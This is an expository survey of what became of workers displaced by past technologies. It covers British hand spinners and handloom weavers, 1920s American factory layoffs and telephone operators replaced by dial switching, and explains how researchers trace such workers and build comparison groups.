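# Where displaced workers went in past waves of technological job loss

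## What counts as losing a job to technology, and how are the workers traced?

Technological job loss occurs when a machine, a computer program or a new production process takes over work that people did for pay. It dates back at least to the first factories. Spinning machines ended most hand spinning in Britain, dial equipment replaced telephone operators in American cities between the world wars, and computers and robots later took over much clerical and assembly work. Economists have long argued about whether such changes reduce the number of jobs in an economy. A narrower question is where the people who held the lost jobs went and how they fared. Governments rarely count these people separately, so researchers reconstruct their careers from surveys, old censuses and payroll files, each of which is missing some people.

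### Who counts as displaced

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer cut it or closed down. People who quit or are dismissed for misconduct do not count. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025. The Bureau concentrates on the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, which is closer to the meaning of "established" here.

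Technological displacement is job loss caused mainly by a new machine, program or process that does the work. Official figures do not measure it, because the survey behind them does not list technology as a reason for losing a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note*, respondents choose among six reasons. Three count as displacement, and the others are that a seasonal job ended, that the respondent's own business failed, and "some other reason". A bookkeeper whose firm bought accounting software would probably answer that the firm abolished her position (44 percent of the long-tenured workers gave that reason in 2026), and so would a bookkeeper whose firm merged two offices.

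A better questionnaire might not help much, because even the employer may not know whether technology caused a layoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Case Studies of Displaced Workers* (1964) began with a search for layoffs due to technological change alone, but reported that such cases were "difficult to find". It instead covered five cases where technology was one of several causes: an oil refinery, an automotive equipment plant, a glass jar plant, a floor covering plant and two iron foundries. The other causes included customers' switching to a product made of a different material, the loss of an important industrial buyer, a worn-out plant, and a history of conflict between management and labour. In every case the researchers found it extremely hard to tell which factor was decisive. Technology can also be behind some of the other causes. A plant may be "outmoded" because a competitor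 bought newer machines, in which case technology destroyed jobs at a plant that never installed those machines.

A new technology can eliminate jobs without automating them. In *Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) use the term only for machines that do work people used to do. Cars ruined the carriage trade without doing a carriage maker's work, and telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen and colleagues found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 they could attribute largely to automation. Usually a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, and the employer then needs fewer people or hires fewer new ones.

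Displacement by automation is hard to see as it happens because few workers leave at a time. In Dutch firms that made a major investment in automation, about 2 percent more of the established staff left in the first year than at similar firms, and small numbers continued to leave afterward. Studies of mass layoffs, by contrast, typically look at firms that cut 30 percent or more of their workforce. Bessen and colleagues could not tell which of the Dutch workers had lost their jobs and which had quit, and some of the workers might not have been sure themselves.

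Most of the best data on what happens to workers after a layoff therefore covers layoffs of every kind. Using it as evidence on technology assumes that the cause of a layoff makes little difference to where people go next. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it is weakest when a machine eliminates demand for a skill everywhere at once, because workers then can't look for the same job at another employer, as a machinist could if his plant had only lost a big customer.

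### Incumbents and later cohorts

A machine's effect on the number of jobs is separate from its effect on the people who held them, and one can be good while the other is bad. Incumbents are the people working in an occupation when employers automate it, and later cohorts are the younger people who would otherwise have entered it.

American cotton mills mechanised for more than a century before the 1940s, yet their workforce grew to about 400,000 because so many more people bought cloth as it became cheaper. Any given weaver could still have been ruined if the mills hired somebody else.

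*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) separates the two groups most clearly, using a different sample for each. It studies the American telephone company AT&T, which replaced manual switchboards with dial equipment one city at a time. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women in work did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew. Ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working than similar women, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. A study of the young women alone would have missed these losses.

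### Where a displaced worker can end up

A destination is what a displaced worker is doing some years after the loss, including not working. The possibilities are:

- another wage job, in the same line of work or a different one; when the new job needs less skill and usually pays less, economists speak of occupational downgrading
- self-employment, which is solo self-employment if the person has no employees, and necessity self-employment if the person took it up for lack of a wage job and not to pursue a business opportunity
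- gig work, meaning paid tasks done as an independent contractor; where an app or website arranges the tasks, it is platform gig work
- informal work, which is paid work outside labour registration, taxation and social insurance
- unemployment, meaning no job but a continuing search for one
- retirement or another exit from the labour force, such as illness, study or care of relatives
- a predatory scheme, an offer of income or training that profits mainly from the fees, purchases or deposits of the people it recruits.

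The categories overlap. Most gig workers are also solo self-employed, and someone can draw a pension and sell unregistered goods in the same week. Official counts use much broader categories. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 66 percent of long-tenured displaced workers back in work, 18 percent unemployed and 16 percent out of the labour force. Of the 1.9 million who had lost full-time wage jobs and were working again, 1.6 million had another full-time wage job, and the other 300,000 or so were working part-time or for themselves.

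### Four kinds of evidence

The obvious way to trace displaced workers is to survey them. In the early 1960s the Bureau of Labor Statistics mailed questionnaires to workers' homes, wrote again to those who did not answer, and then telephoned or visited a sample of those who still had not replied. The people in this sample had much the same job status as those who had answered earlier, but they were more bitter towards their old employer or union, and several suspected that the company was behind the survey. The gap between layoff and survey ranged from 6 to 21 months, which matters a great deal because workers surveyed later had more time to find a job.

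The modern American survey, a supplement to a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, has a similar problem. It is taken in a single January and covers the previous three calendar years, so it groups people who lost a job last month with people who lost one three years ago. It also relies on memory, sometimes that of another member of the household, and leaves out people whose own business failed.

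For older episodes, where nobody ran a survey, historians look for the same person in successive censuses, usually by name, birth year and birthplace. This works tolerably for men, but most American women changed their names at marriage, which makes them hard to trace. To follow telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on FamilySearch, a public website. They found about 35 percent of the 96,183 operators in the 1920 census there and could follow about half of those to the next census, which left 16,253 operators, or 17 percent. They reweighted the sample to make it more representative, though women with no descendants to research them were presumably less likely to be in it at all. Censuses are also taken only every ten years, so an operator who spent three years out of work before becoming a typist looks the same as one who moved directly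 between the two jobs.

Tax and social insurance records don't depend on workers' memories. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage workers from 1974 to 1986, together with data on their employers. The records didn't show why workers left, so quits, firings and layoffs looked alike. The economists therefore concentrated on workers who left firms whose employment had dropped more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, on the grounds that few people leave such a firm by choice.

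Around 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms had no later earnings recorded in the Pennsylvania files. Some had no work, while others had retired, moved to another state or gone into business for themselves. Researchers could not tell these groups apart from the files.

Newer records cover a much wider area but still have gaps. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) pooled payroll records from 43 American states, so most workers who move between states no longer drop out of the data. They kept only the employer that paid each worker the most in a given year, which hides side jobs, and their data exclude federal employees. Payroll records also omit informal work. In a country where such work is common, a factory worker who becomes a street seller looks the same in the records as one who never works again.

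Some studies compare areas that a shock hit hard with areas it mostly spared, instead of tracing individual workers. Autor and colleagues used this design to study Chinese import competition rather than technology. To measure each local labour market's exposure, they took the growth of Chinese imports in every industry and weighted it by that industry's share of local jobs in 2000. They then estimated the effect of exposure from the differences between areas. Economists use the same design to study industrial robots.

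These estimates measure only differences between areas, however. If a shock eliminated the same number of jobs in every area, the method would show no effect, so its results do not add up to a national total.

The people in a region also change over time, so regional employment can recover even when displaced workers do not. Autor and colleagues could check this because they also had payroll records. After 2010 the exposed areas more than made up their lost employment, but the people who had worked in manufacturing there at the start, on average, did not recover. The new jobs went largely to immigrants and to young people entering work for the first time. The older manufacturing workers had mostly stayed in the same areas, many of them without jobs.

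### Compared with whom?

Suppose that 1,000 workers lose their jobs and that five years later 80 of them are self-employed. It is tempting to say that displacement made 80 people self-employed. But people start businesses all the time. Suppose that among 1,000 similar workers who kept their jobs, 60 are self-employed five years later. Then displacement accounts for 20 of the 80, and the other 60 would probably have gone that way regardless. The similar workers are the comparison group, and nearly every credible number on displaced workers depends on one. (The 20 is itself a net figure. Displacement might have pushed 30 people into business and stopped 10 others who had been saving up to start one.)

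The raw count can be badly misleading for telephone operators. Their turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, and many left paid work as they grew older, so most would have left the job within ten years whether or not their exchange switched to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compared operators with working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighbourhood, with an average of 4.7 women for each operator they could match. Bessen and colleagues compared workers at Dutch firms that automated with workers at firms that automated a few years later, reasoning that these firms resemble each other more than they resemble firms that never automate.

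Comparing displaced workers with those who kept their jobs in the same plant can misstate the losses from displacement. An employer may keep the more productive people, whose pay would have risen faster anyway, so the comparison can overstate the losses. It can also understate them, because workers who stay at a failing firm often lose pay too.

Researchers measure lost earnings as the gap between what displaced workers earn and what the comparison group earns. They start measuring early because Jacobson and colleagues found that pay begins to fall well before a layoff, as the firm's troubles build. Using the last year's pay as the baseline would therefore understate the loss. The part of the loss that remains years after re-employment is called the earnings scar.

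The size of the loss depends heavily on what happens to people with no earnings. These numbers are invented:

| Five years after the layoff | 1,000 displaced workers | 1,000 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number working | 800 | 950 |
| Average pay of those working | $34,000 | $40,000 |
| Average over all 1,000, with non-workers at zero | $27,200 | $38,000 |

Among people with jobs, displaced workers earn $6,000 less, a loss of 15 percent. Including the 200 people without jobs, who lost the most, raises the loss to $10,800, or 28 percent.

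Jacobson and colleagues left such people out by requiring every worker in their sample to have some wages in each calendar year. Some people with no recorded earnings were self-employed or working in another state, and counting their earnings as zero would have exaggerated the loss. But the rule also removed anyone who never found another job. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied one method to seven European countries. They found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost three times as much in earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of the southern Europeans found work again. A study of re-employed workers alone would miss much of that gap.

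The choice of comparison group can change the answer just as much. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs through 1986, and estimated the long-term loss at 25 percent a year. Most later studies also used workers who never lose a job. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that such workers are unusually lucky, and illustrates this with a simple model. Everyone earns a wage *w* when working and nothing otherwise. Each year everyone has the same risk *δ* of losing their job, and anyone who loses a job finds another at the same wage for the following year. A layoff therefore costs one year's pay and has no lasting effect.

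Suppose *w* is $40,000 and *δ* is 10 percent. In later years a displaced worker earns (1 − *δ*)*w* on average, or $36,000, because ordinary bad luck continues. A comparison worker, chosen because they never lose a job, earns $40,000 every year. Comparing the two produces an apparent permanent loss of $4,000 a year that the original layoff did not cause.

Krolikowski instead compares people who lost a job in a given year with people who did not lose one that year, whatever happened to them before or after. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, the usual method gave an earnings loss of about 25 percent after ten years, and his gave under 5 percent. His method understates the loss if one layoff makes the next more likely, as it often does, and after adjusting for that he put the ten-year loss at under 10 percent. The 25 percent figure is closer to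 the earnings lost when someone loses a secure career, including the effects of every later layoff, while the lower figures approximate the earnings lost from one layoff by someone who might well have had another.

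## What became of Britain's hand spinners and handloom weavers?

Nobody can say what share of Britain's hand spinners and handloom weavers went to each destination. They lost their work to machines before anyone kept payroll files on such workers, and the individual census returns that economists now search by computer begin in 1851, about twenty years after factories had taken over spinning completely. Historians rely instead on travellers' notes, parishes' replies to government questionnaires, and weavers' evidence to Parliament. These sources are good evidence of whether a district had work, but much weaker evidence of what became of any one person.

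### The hand spinners

Spinning twists raw wool, cotton or flax into yarn for weaving. Until about 1770 women and children did it at home on a wheel and were paid by the amount they produced. A dealer brought the fibre and collected the yarn. Spinners often stopped at harvest and resumed in winter, when there was little farm work. The economic historian Joyce Burnette points out that one weaver could use up the yarn of as many as ten spinners. Even a modest cloth industry therefore needed many spinners.

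The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of Britain's population, nearly all of them women and children. His estimate appears in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarises his 2026 study in the journal *Past & Present*. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed as many as 20 percent of women and children.

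No one counted spinners at the time. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, divided the amount of fibre Britain had to spin by the amount one spinner could get through, which gave the equivalent of more than 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Most women fitted spinning around other jobs, so the number who did some of it must have been higher. Craig Muldrew, working from exports and household budgets, estimated that perhaps 10 percent of England's population spun. On either estimate, spinning was probably the largest job outside farming.

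In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 the newest machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Some women gained at first from the spinning jenny, which turned several spindles at once and was small enough for a cottage. Tilly (1994), in *Connections*, notes that for a brief period women who worked a jenny could sometimes out-earn male weavers. The mule, a heavier machine that needed animal, water or steam power, ended this. It stood in a shed or factory and took great physical strength to run, and by 1800 most factory spinners were men. Cotton hand spinners lost their work first, and wool and flax spinners later.

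To trace the loss, Schneider searched more than 200 written sources for evidence of whether women in a given place could find work, and what kind. Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured England around 1770, reported work for women nearly everywhere and spinning in more than half the places he described. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1832 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system under which parishes supported their own poor, sent out a questionnaire, and it published the replies in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent seasonal work (some gave both answers) and 14 percent none. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

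Young and the commission did not cover all the same places, so the change might only reflect which parishes were in each survey. Schneider therefore compared the locations that appear in both. Around 1770, all of them had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 percent had spinning. In the replies to the commission, none of these locations reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 percent reported seasonal work for women.

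This before-and-after comparison has no control group of similar parishes that never had spinning to lose. Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that demand for labour on arable farms was falling in the same decades, so women would have had less work in 1834 even without the spinning mule. The case for blaming the machines rests on which kinds of work were short. Women had spun in the months when farms did not need them, and the parishes complained of a lack of seasonal and irregular work as well as of spinning itself.

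The factories had too few jobs for these women. In the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider subtracts the women's share from the original 8 percent and concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find other work. The mills were also far from many of the spinners. Early mills needed fast rivers, so they were built in the Peak District and south-western Lancashire, while hand spinners lived all over the country, with many in East Anglia and the West Country. Factories in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinning had paid, but they had few jobs for husbands, so families had little reason to move. Many mill owners hired orphans from the parishes instead.

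Spinners who lived near the cotton trade had the best chance of finding other work. Tilly reports that some began cleaning raw cotton at home for the factories, a job whose pay had collapsed by the mid-1790s, and that others moved into handweaving, which was booming. Further south and east, women often went on doing farm work in season and spent the rest of the year at home, dependent on a husband's or father's wage. In low-wage farming counties that wage was too small to support a family, and Humphries and Schneider find that such families frequently turned to parish relief. Officials made half-hearted efforts to move people to the factory districts.

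A modern unemployment survey would have missed many of these women, because it counts only people who are looking for a job. Many parishes told the commission that there were no jobs for women, or too few. Some scholars argue that British women withdrew from paid work in the nineteenth century because they preferred housework or leisure, but if that were the main reason, the parishes should have reported jobs that no woman wanted. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is probably an important reason why women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

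Indian spinners, who lost their market to English machine-made yarn soon afterwards, had even fewer options. According to Tilly, women turned to farm labour that paid less than spinning had, and widows whose in-laws had rejected them suffered most.

### Why weavers first gained and then lost

Machine-made yarn still needed weaving, and until the 1810s almost all weavers worked by hand. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, demand for weavers soared, and their earnings rose in a period later called the golden age of the handloom weaver. Robert Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings contributed to the weavers' decline. The more a weaver earned, the more an employer could save by replacing him, so inventors could make money from a fairly clumsy power loom that would not have been worth developing if weavers had stayed poor. As power looms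 spread, the price of cloth fell and the weavers' earnings fell with it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of cloth takes a hand weaver ten hours, and takes a factory four hours of labour plus 12 pence for the machine. When everyone earns 1½ pence an hour, the hand-woven piece costs 15 pence and the factory piece 18, so nobody builds the factory. When everyone earns 3 pence an hour, the hand-woven piece costs 30 pence and the factory piece 24, so the same poor machine is now profitable. Allen has made a similar argument about spinning machines. Humphries and Schneider (2019) reject it in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, arguing that spinners' earnings were modest and did not rise in the eighteenth century. There is much less doubt that weavers' earnings were high.

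The same arithmetic helps to explain why hand weaving took so long to disappear. If factory hands still earn 3 pence an hour, a weaver who accepts 2 pence can undercut them by selling his cloth for 20 pence. When the machine improves, he must take another pay cut to keep doing so. Early in the century a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom, but by the mid-1820s its technical advantage was as much as seven and a half to one.

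Acemoglu and Johnson, economists at MIT, have assembled figures for cotton weavers, mostly from series that a statistician named Wood compiled in 1910. (A shilling was 12 pence, and 20 shillings made a pound.)

| Year | Hand weavers in cotton | Average weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s 0d | almost none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 6s 3d | 100,000 or more by 1833 |

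In 1806 a weaver earned about twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory. By 1820 he earned a fifth less than the factory worker, although factory pay had barely changed. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought, on average, 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and only 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers' output varied a great deal, so weekly incomes are hard to estimate from piece rates. Weavers also had some reason to exaggerate, since the inquiries of the time arose from their requests for help. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

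Most of the fall in pay came before power looms were common. Even at the best speeds of the mid-1820s, the power looms of 1820 would have done the work of about 106,000 hand looms, and there were 240,000 hand weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the whole collapse to automation. Tilly puts more weight on the former spinners, linen and wool weavers, and Irish migrants who crowded into a trade that was easy to learn. Their arrival allowed merchants to cut rates, and merchants did so steadily after 1805. Power looms probably better explain why pay never recovered than why it first fell.

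### Staying at the loom

For adult men, the most common outcome was probably to stay in the trade they already had. There were about as many cotton hand weavers in 1831 as in 1820, although the number of power looms grew roughly sevenfold over that period. Some weavers died and others joined, so they were not all the same people, but the trade clearly did not empty as its pay collapsed.

Weavers who stayed in the trade worked far more for less pay. By the usual account, weavers in the golden age worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. By the 1830s, weavers worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Those who wove more to make up for a lower rate also added to the supply of cloth, which would have pushed the rate down further.

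The historian David Landes thought handloom weavers stayed in the trade because of "the obstinacy and tenacity of men" who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. That may be part of the explanation, but many weavers had nowhere else to go. Spinning was already mechanised, factories hired few weavers before the 1820s, and no other industry nearby was growing fast. Acemoglu and Johnson suppose that going back to the land was hard too, partly because landowners had enclosed so many of the commons. The Select Committee on Emigration (1827), in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, found that most other kinds of work were in a "state of repletion", with no room for more people. It also described a group in the Lancashire countryside who rented a few acres and used their earnings from weaving to help pay the high rent, so the fall in the rates paid for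 cloth put their farms at risk too.

Hand weaving lasted longest for cloth that machines could not easily make. The power loom suited some materials and qualities of cloth better than others, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. The number of hand looms in and around Dunfermline, where weavers made patterned linen tablecloths, grew from 1,650 in 1818 to 3,700 in 1837 (Murray 1976, *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers*). Scotland still had more than 84,000 working hand looms in 1838, just over half of them in cotton. But Murray finds that poverty among Scottish weavers grew over the period.

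During the slump of 1825 to 1827, perhaps half to three-quarters of the hand weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*. Those with work earned between 5 and 8 shillings a week. Families sold their furniture to buy food, and in April 1826 some of the weavers broke into the mills and smashed the power looms. Many had needed parish relief to top up their wages even in better years, so for them, receiving relief did not mean they had left weaving.

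### Who left the loom

Women and children in weavers' families were more likely than the men to enter the mills. Factory owners preferred them for the new power looms because they accepted lower wages, and some towns had few factory jobs for men. A member of the parliamentary commission that investigated the weavers in 1840 wrote that in most cases the wife and children contributed substantially to their own support. A father might work a hand loom in the cellar while two daughters worked power looms nearby, and their wages could matter more than his. Tilly argues that this mix of hand and factory work allowed many older weavers to keep weaving. Men eventually entered the factories too, first in spinning and then in weaving.

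So a weaver ruined by the power loom might be supported by relatives who worked one. A study of men alone would exaggerate the loss to their households, though a study of households would hide the men's own losses. It also helped that the new mills were in the same district. In the Pays de Caux, a farming region of Normandy, the hand weavers held on until the 1860s, but the power-loom factories had opened near Rouen, so many families had to return to farm labour or move to a city.

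Weavers could also emigrate, but it was expensive. The 1827 committee backed a plan to spend £75,000 on sending a little over 1,200 families, between 6,000 and 7,000 people, to the North American colonies. That was about £60 a family, or roughly four years' pay for a weaver on 6 shillings a week. A charitable committee offered £25,000 if others would provide the rest. Even if carried out in full, the plan would have moved only a small fraction of a trade with some 240,000 workers, not counting their wives and children.

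Parishes paid for relief by taxing local householders. The 1827 committee also reported that relief had gone on for so long in the weaving districts that the poorest of these taxpayers were themselves asking for help.

E. P. Thompson claimed that handloom weaving died out because old weavers died, some of them early from hunger and overwork, and nobody replaced them. Later historians have disputed both his dates and his explanation. Few have tested the claim about early deaths, although parish registers in east Lancashire record many deaths of children and young adults in 1826. The dates depend on what historians count. In *The labour force* (2011), a chapter from a book he first published in 1969, Duncan Bythell writes that cotton hand weavers had effectively disappeared by the late 1840s. Tilly dates the replacement of most hand looms to the 1860s.

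Census records do show one trade, bootmaking, dying out for lack of recruits, though it mechanised later. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a study of more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. As machines took over English bootmaking, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged. The number of artisans fell because young men stopped entering the trade, while established bootmakers rarely lost it. Cotton weaving differed in that people kept joining it for years after pay had begun to fall. A French traveller whom Tilly quotes thought there were too many weavers, and that the only remedy was for fewer young men to take up the loom.

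### Artisans who turned to street selling

Some displaced artisans probably ended up selling goods in the street. The best-known evidence comes from *London Labour and the London Poor*, for which the journalist Henry Mayhew interviewed hundreds of poor Londoners around 1850. He divided street sellers into those born to the work, those who chose it, and those driven to it by circumstances, who would now be called the necessity self-employed. This last group included people who could not get work in their own trade.

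An interview like this can show that some displaced artisans became street sellers, what a seller earned and how he explained his descent. It cannot show how many artisans did so, because Mayhew started from people who were already on the street. He would have missed a tailor who had found work in a warehouse, emigrated or gone to live with his son. Counting them would have required starting with a list of displaced workers and following all of them, as later studies of telephone operators did.

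Mayhew's interviews are also weak evidence on technology. London artisans in these years often complained of subcontractors who paid starvation rates for cheap handmade goods, and a man could lose his trade to them even if no machine was involved. Mayhew also interviewed Londoners, while most cotton weavers lived in Lancashire or the west of Scotland.

### Did machines cause lasting mass unemployment?

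Schneider wrote his study partly to challenge economists and historians who doubt that technology has ever caused large and lasting unemployment. The most prominent is Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) point out that fears about machines often return when growth is slow, as they did in the 1930s. In their account, living standards have risen over the past two centuries and predictions of calamity have mostly failed. They argue that the problem with factories during the Industrial Revolution was the poor quality of the work, not a shortage of it.

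The two sides are partly measuring different things. Mokyr and colleagues mostly look at the whole economy over the long run, and they accept that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to reflect the new productivity. A woman who lost her spinning work at 25 in 1790 would have been 69 when the Poor Law commission published its report in 1834. She could have spent her whole adult life short of work even if the optimists are right about the economy.

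But historians also disagree about whether other jobs absorbed the people whom machines displaced. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in 1919 that weaving took in the surplus labour from spinning, and that this was why spinners stopped rioting after 1779. Early nineteenth-century economists concluded from this that machinery did no lasting harm. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but reversed himself in 1821, after weavers' pay had collapsed. The Hammonds' evidence came from the cotton districts, where weaving was booming. Most of the parishes Schneider studied, which are spread over the whole country, had no such boom.

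Wages across the economy fit his account better than they fit a quick recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson find that wages, adjusted for prices, were largely flat from the end of the 1700s to 1820 and probably did not start rising until some time in the 1830s. If employers elsewhere had been competing for displaced spinners and weavers, pay should have risen sooner. This is only indirect evidence, however, because war, bad harvests and a growing population also held wages down.

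Schneider acknowledges that he cannot say how many spinners became unemployed. He can estimate how many people spun before the machines and show that many places lacked work for women afterwards, but part of the 7.5 percent surely found jobs outside the textile factories. He also regards spinning as an extreme case, because so many people did it and output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. He and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have since found several other technologies that replaced large numbers of workers, and some of these led to long-term unemployment.

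## Where did American workers go when machines replaced them, 1920 to 1970?

By the late 1920s, American researchers could find people who had lost their jobs and ask what they were doing now, which nobody had done for Britain's hand spinners. The question had become urgent. Manufacturers produced 42 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 585,000 fewer workers, according to a labour movement statement printed in *Unemployment in the United States*. In each of the two previous decades, they had added between 1.9 and 2.5 million workers. The statement is partisan, and starting in 1919 helps its argument because factories had grown so much during the war. But its question about the displaced workers, "where do they go?", could by then be partly answered from a survey.

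Isador Lubin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, followed up workers laid off by factories in three cities in 1928 and published the results in *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry* (1929). The labour statement in *Unemployment in the United States* quotes his main figures. Of the people who had found work, only 11.5 percent did so within a month. Over 60 percent had been out of work for more than three months, and 32 percent for at least six. Only 31 percent had found any temporary work, and most of the families lived on their savings.

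Of the displaced workers who found jobs, 54 percent changed their line of work entirely, a third found work in the same industry, and fewer than one in ten got their old jobs back. Experienced clothing cutters became gasoline station attendants, warehouse watchmen and clerks in meat markets. A machinist sold hosiery for a mail-order house, a skilled lathe operator ran a mixer in a cement brick plant, and a welding machine operator went to work on a farm. Of those with new jobs, 48 percent had taken a pay cut.

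These figures probably understate the damage, because those on pay and occupation exclude workers who were still looking for jobs. Few of the men over 45 had found work. This was before the Depression, in what most Americans regarded as good times. The labour statement attributes these workers' job losses to machinery, but the figures it quotes do not separate machines from the other reasons a factory might cut jobs. Lubin's survey is therefore better evidence of what happened to laid-off factory workers in the 1920s than of the effect of machines on them.

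### Telephone operators

Dial telephones are a much clearer case, because the equipment took over one specific task on a known date. At a manual exchange, operators connected calls by plugging wires into switchboard jacks. Dialing instead sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange to complete the circuit. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. AT&T expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. It kept some for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

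About 2 percent of American working women were telephone operators in 1920. Because turnover was so high, many more had done the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time between 1910 and 1940. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

National employment totals don't show that dial telephones were displacing operators in the 1920s. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though 32 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials by then, because the network was growing so fast that the remaining manual exchanges needed more staff. The total did not fall until the 1930s, when it dropped to 153,000. The age of the workforce changed more than its size. Young, white, American-born women fell from 69 percent of operators in 1920 to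 28 percent in 1940, as the remaining work went to older and more experienced women.

The Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. Feigenbaum and Gross summarise where the women were a year after losing their jobs:

| Situation after a year | Women |
|---|---|
| Working for the telephone company again, some in other cities | 18 |
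| Shops | 10 |
| Clerical jobs | 8 |
| Private switchboards, such as those in offices and hotels | 7 |
| Factories | 4 |
| Other jobs, including waitress, nurse and beautician | 4 |
| Not re-employed | 27 |

Many of those with jobs had first been unemployed for a while and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find places for the women, so they may have had more help than displaced workers usually get. There is also no comparison group, and operators normally left so quickly that some of the 27 might have stopped working that year anyway.

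Feigenbaum and Gross got around this problem by using the dates on which cities switched to dial telephones, which they collected from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where everyone usually switched at once. Of about 2,850 such cities, 261 had switched by 1940. Size was by far the best predictor of which cities switched, because larger manual exchanges were harder to run. Beyond that, the timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939.

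The researchers compared telephone operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses with their matched neighbours ten years later, then checked whether the gap between the two groups was different in cities that had switched to dial. In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be operators ten years later. In cities that switched, the gap was 8 to 9 points smaller. So the switch displaced roughly a third of the women who would otherwise have stayed in the job.

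| Age when first observed | Operator–neighbour gap in staying an operator, no switch | Change after a switch | Change in chance of working at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 17 points | 5 points lower | 3 to 4 points lower |
| 21 to 25 | 25 points | 7 to 8 points lower | about 3 points lower |
| 26 and over | 40 points | 12 to 14 points lower | about 7 points lower |

The estimates in the last column are imprecise for women under 26 and could be due to chance. Those for older women are more precise, and they are the most worrying result in the study. Over half of the women aged 26 and over who lost operator jobs to dial telephones were not working by the next census. These women were the most likely to have made a career of operating, at a time when few other jobs offered women a career.

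Very few incumbents stayed in related work. A switch raised an operator's chance of having another job in the telephone industry by about 1 point, and had almost no effect on her chance of running a switchboard for another kind of employer. This is a little surprising, because the Women's Bureau found 7 of the 78 women on private switchboards after a year. Perhaps those jobs did not last, or the two cities were unusual. In *Adjusting to Automation*, an essay on the history blog Broadstreet, Feigenbaum writes that despite "PR noises" about retraining, AT&T largely left its operators to fend for themselves.

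Operators often married anyway, and the switch to dial made no detectable difference to marriage among younger women. It may have slightly raised the chance that older single women married, though the evidence is weak. Newspapers had suggested that marriage would solve the problem, and the *Indianapolis Star* reported in 1925 that 25 of the city's 250 operators would soon marry. Women already working as operators when the switch came did become more likely to move away, especially those over 20.

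Operators who were still working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to be in an occupation that paid less than their old one. On average, their occupations paid about 5 percent less than they would have without the switch to dial telephones. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of women in each occupation in that year. The figures may therefore miss part of the loss, because an operator who became an unusually badly paid secretary is counted as earning a typical secretary's pay.

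### Why the next generation still found work

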